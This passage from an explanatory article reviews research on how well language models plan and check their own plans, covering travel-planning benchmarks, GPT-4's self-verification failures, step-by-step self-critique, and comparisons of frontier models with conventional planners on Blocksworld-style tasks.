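Some of the remaining failures came from breaking two TravelPlanner rules, which forbid repeating a restaurant and combining flights with driving one's own car. When Choi and colleagues told ATLAS these rules, its success rate rose from 44.4% to 59.4%. The solver's score of 93.3% therefore reflects knowledge of the rules as well as better calculation. Even when told the rules, ATLAS failed on about two requests in five, and its errors included illogical routes between cities and invented details.

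Accurate feedback helped ATLAS far more than its own checks did. In a test with live web search, only 26.1% of its first plans were valid. The researchers then imitated a user's feedback by telling it which constraints each plan had violated. After two rounds, 83.9% of its plans were valid, compared with 58.9% for the standard ReAct agent. A real traveller might not notice every violation, so this feedback was closer to an LLM-Modulo critic's than to a typical customer's.

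### How well models check their own plans

Checking a plan should be easier than finding one, since it only involves going through the plan once instead of searching millions of combinations. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether that holds for GPT-4. They gave it 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
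- **Graph colouring:** colour a set of points so that no two linked points match.
- **Blocksworld:** rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of problem with the actions and conditions renamed, using words such as "succumb" and "pain".

GPT-4 answered each problem once, then with up to 15 rounds of criticism from itself or from a reliable program. In a fourth condition, it made 15 separate attempts with no feedback, and the program picked out any correct answer:

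| Problem | One answer | Criticism from GPT-4 | Program names the first error | 15 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

When GPT-4 criticised its own answers, its score fell on three of the four kinds of problem, largely because it rejected correct answers and replaced them with worse ones. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings.

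Stechly and colleagues conclude that the feedback's content matters little, because separate attempts did about as well. That seems too strong for Blocksworld, where GPT-4 reached 60% when the program reported only that a plan was wrong and 87% when it identified the first error.

A reliable checker can't help if the model never proposes a correct answer. If each attempt at graph colouring had an independent 16% chance of being right, 15 attempts would solve 1 − 0.84¹⁵, or 93% of the problems. GPT-4 actually solved 40%, so it must have had little chance of solving many of the others, even with extra attempts.

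Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results with a different prompt in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro go through its plan one action at a time, stating the conditions each action requires, checking whether they held, and writing out the new position of the blocks. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, this method combined with a majority vote of five checks raised accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3%. Accuracy was 91.5% when a conventional program did the checking instead.

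The instruction to verify each action seems to have been essential. On slightly larger problems, a critique prompt without it raised accuracy only from 56.1% to 57.5%. Most of the remaining mistakes were wrong plans that the model accepted. Self-checking also fell further behind the program on harder problems, reaching 79.5% with up to seven blocks while the program reached 92.7%.

To do the equivalent for a trip, the model would go through the itinerary stop by stop, writing down the time and the money spent so far. In the museum example, it would find the 10:30 arrival as soon as it added the second drive.

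### Puzzles with every fact in the prompt

In Blocksworld, as in other classical planning problems, the planner knows the starting position, the goal, and the conditions and effects of every action. It has no missing facts to look up, so these problems test only calculation. Renaming everything in a problem doesn't affect a conventional planner, but it makes the problem harder for a model that relies on familiar words or remembered examples.

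PlanBench is a standard collection of such problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested ten models without built-in reasoning on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems. The best solved 62.6%, and none reached 5% on the renamed version. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones, and 37.3% when the names were replaced with random strings.

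At the time, these results still favoured conventional programs. Of 110 longer problems needing at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. It correctly identified 27% of impossible problems, but for 54% of them it wrote a full plan that couldn't work. The conventional planner Fast Downward solved all 600 standard problems in about 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds.

More recent models have changed the picture. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. Each conventional planner had 30 minutes per task. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

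| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, a conventional planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks with ordinary names than the winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition's main track for finding any valid plan, and came within three tasks of the winner when the names were random. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a program that spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. That argument is weaker for models that write more tokens on harder problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more on the tasks with random names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that QwQ-32B, a much smaller model, typically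 needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed Blocksworld problem.

Random names don't completely rule out memory, because a model can still recognise a task from its structure. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often did this for four of the eight kinds of task, including Blocksworld, and never for the other four. But random names lowered its score by seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the first and from 141 to 134 in the second. If its score had depended mostly on recognising tasks, it should have fallen more in the second group.

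The result depends on the task, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one group, while the best conventional planner solved 38. In a group about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 tasks, while LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, however long it was, and they write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan. Finding the cheapest basket in DeepPlanning is closer to that harder problem.

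### What better reasoning can replace

A solver's answer follows entirely from the facts and rules it receives, so a model that reasons well enough can reach the same answer from a prompt that contains them, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on most of the classical tasks. Better reasoning can't replace a query for the number of seats left on a train, because that number doesn't follow from anything in the prompt. Every system in this comparison was also given the facts. Hao and colleagues' code retrieved them before the solver started, and Gundawar and colleagues put them in the prompt.

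Reasoning hasn't yet made the calculation reliable in travel planning. Even with the facts supplied, GPT-5.2 met every timing constraint in only a third of WorldTravel's tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5's most common errors on DeepPlanning were failures of the whole plan. These results are surprising because Valmeekam and colleagues class trip planning as scheduling, which is easier in theory than classical planning. One explanation is that the prompts for classical planning state every rule and even include a checklist of common mistakes, while travel requests leave many rules unstated, and a solver wouldn't supply them.

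Better planning also makes a mediocre checker less of a problem. If a share p of a model's plans are correct, and its checker accepts a share a of the correct plans and a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted plans that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pa)

In Stechly and colleagues' test on Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted about 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones. With its 40% success rate at writing plans, a quarter of the plans it accepted would be wrong. If 95% of the plans were correct and GPT-4 checked them no better, only about 1% of the accepted plans would be wrong.

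A conventional check would still be worth running, because adding up fourteen prices or comparing two times takes almost no computation. Deciding what to check is the difficult part, and a language model can help with that. When Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write the critics' code from a description of each critic's purpose, most of the code needed only small corrections.
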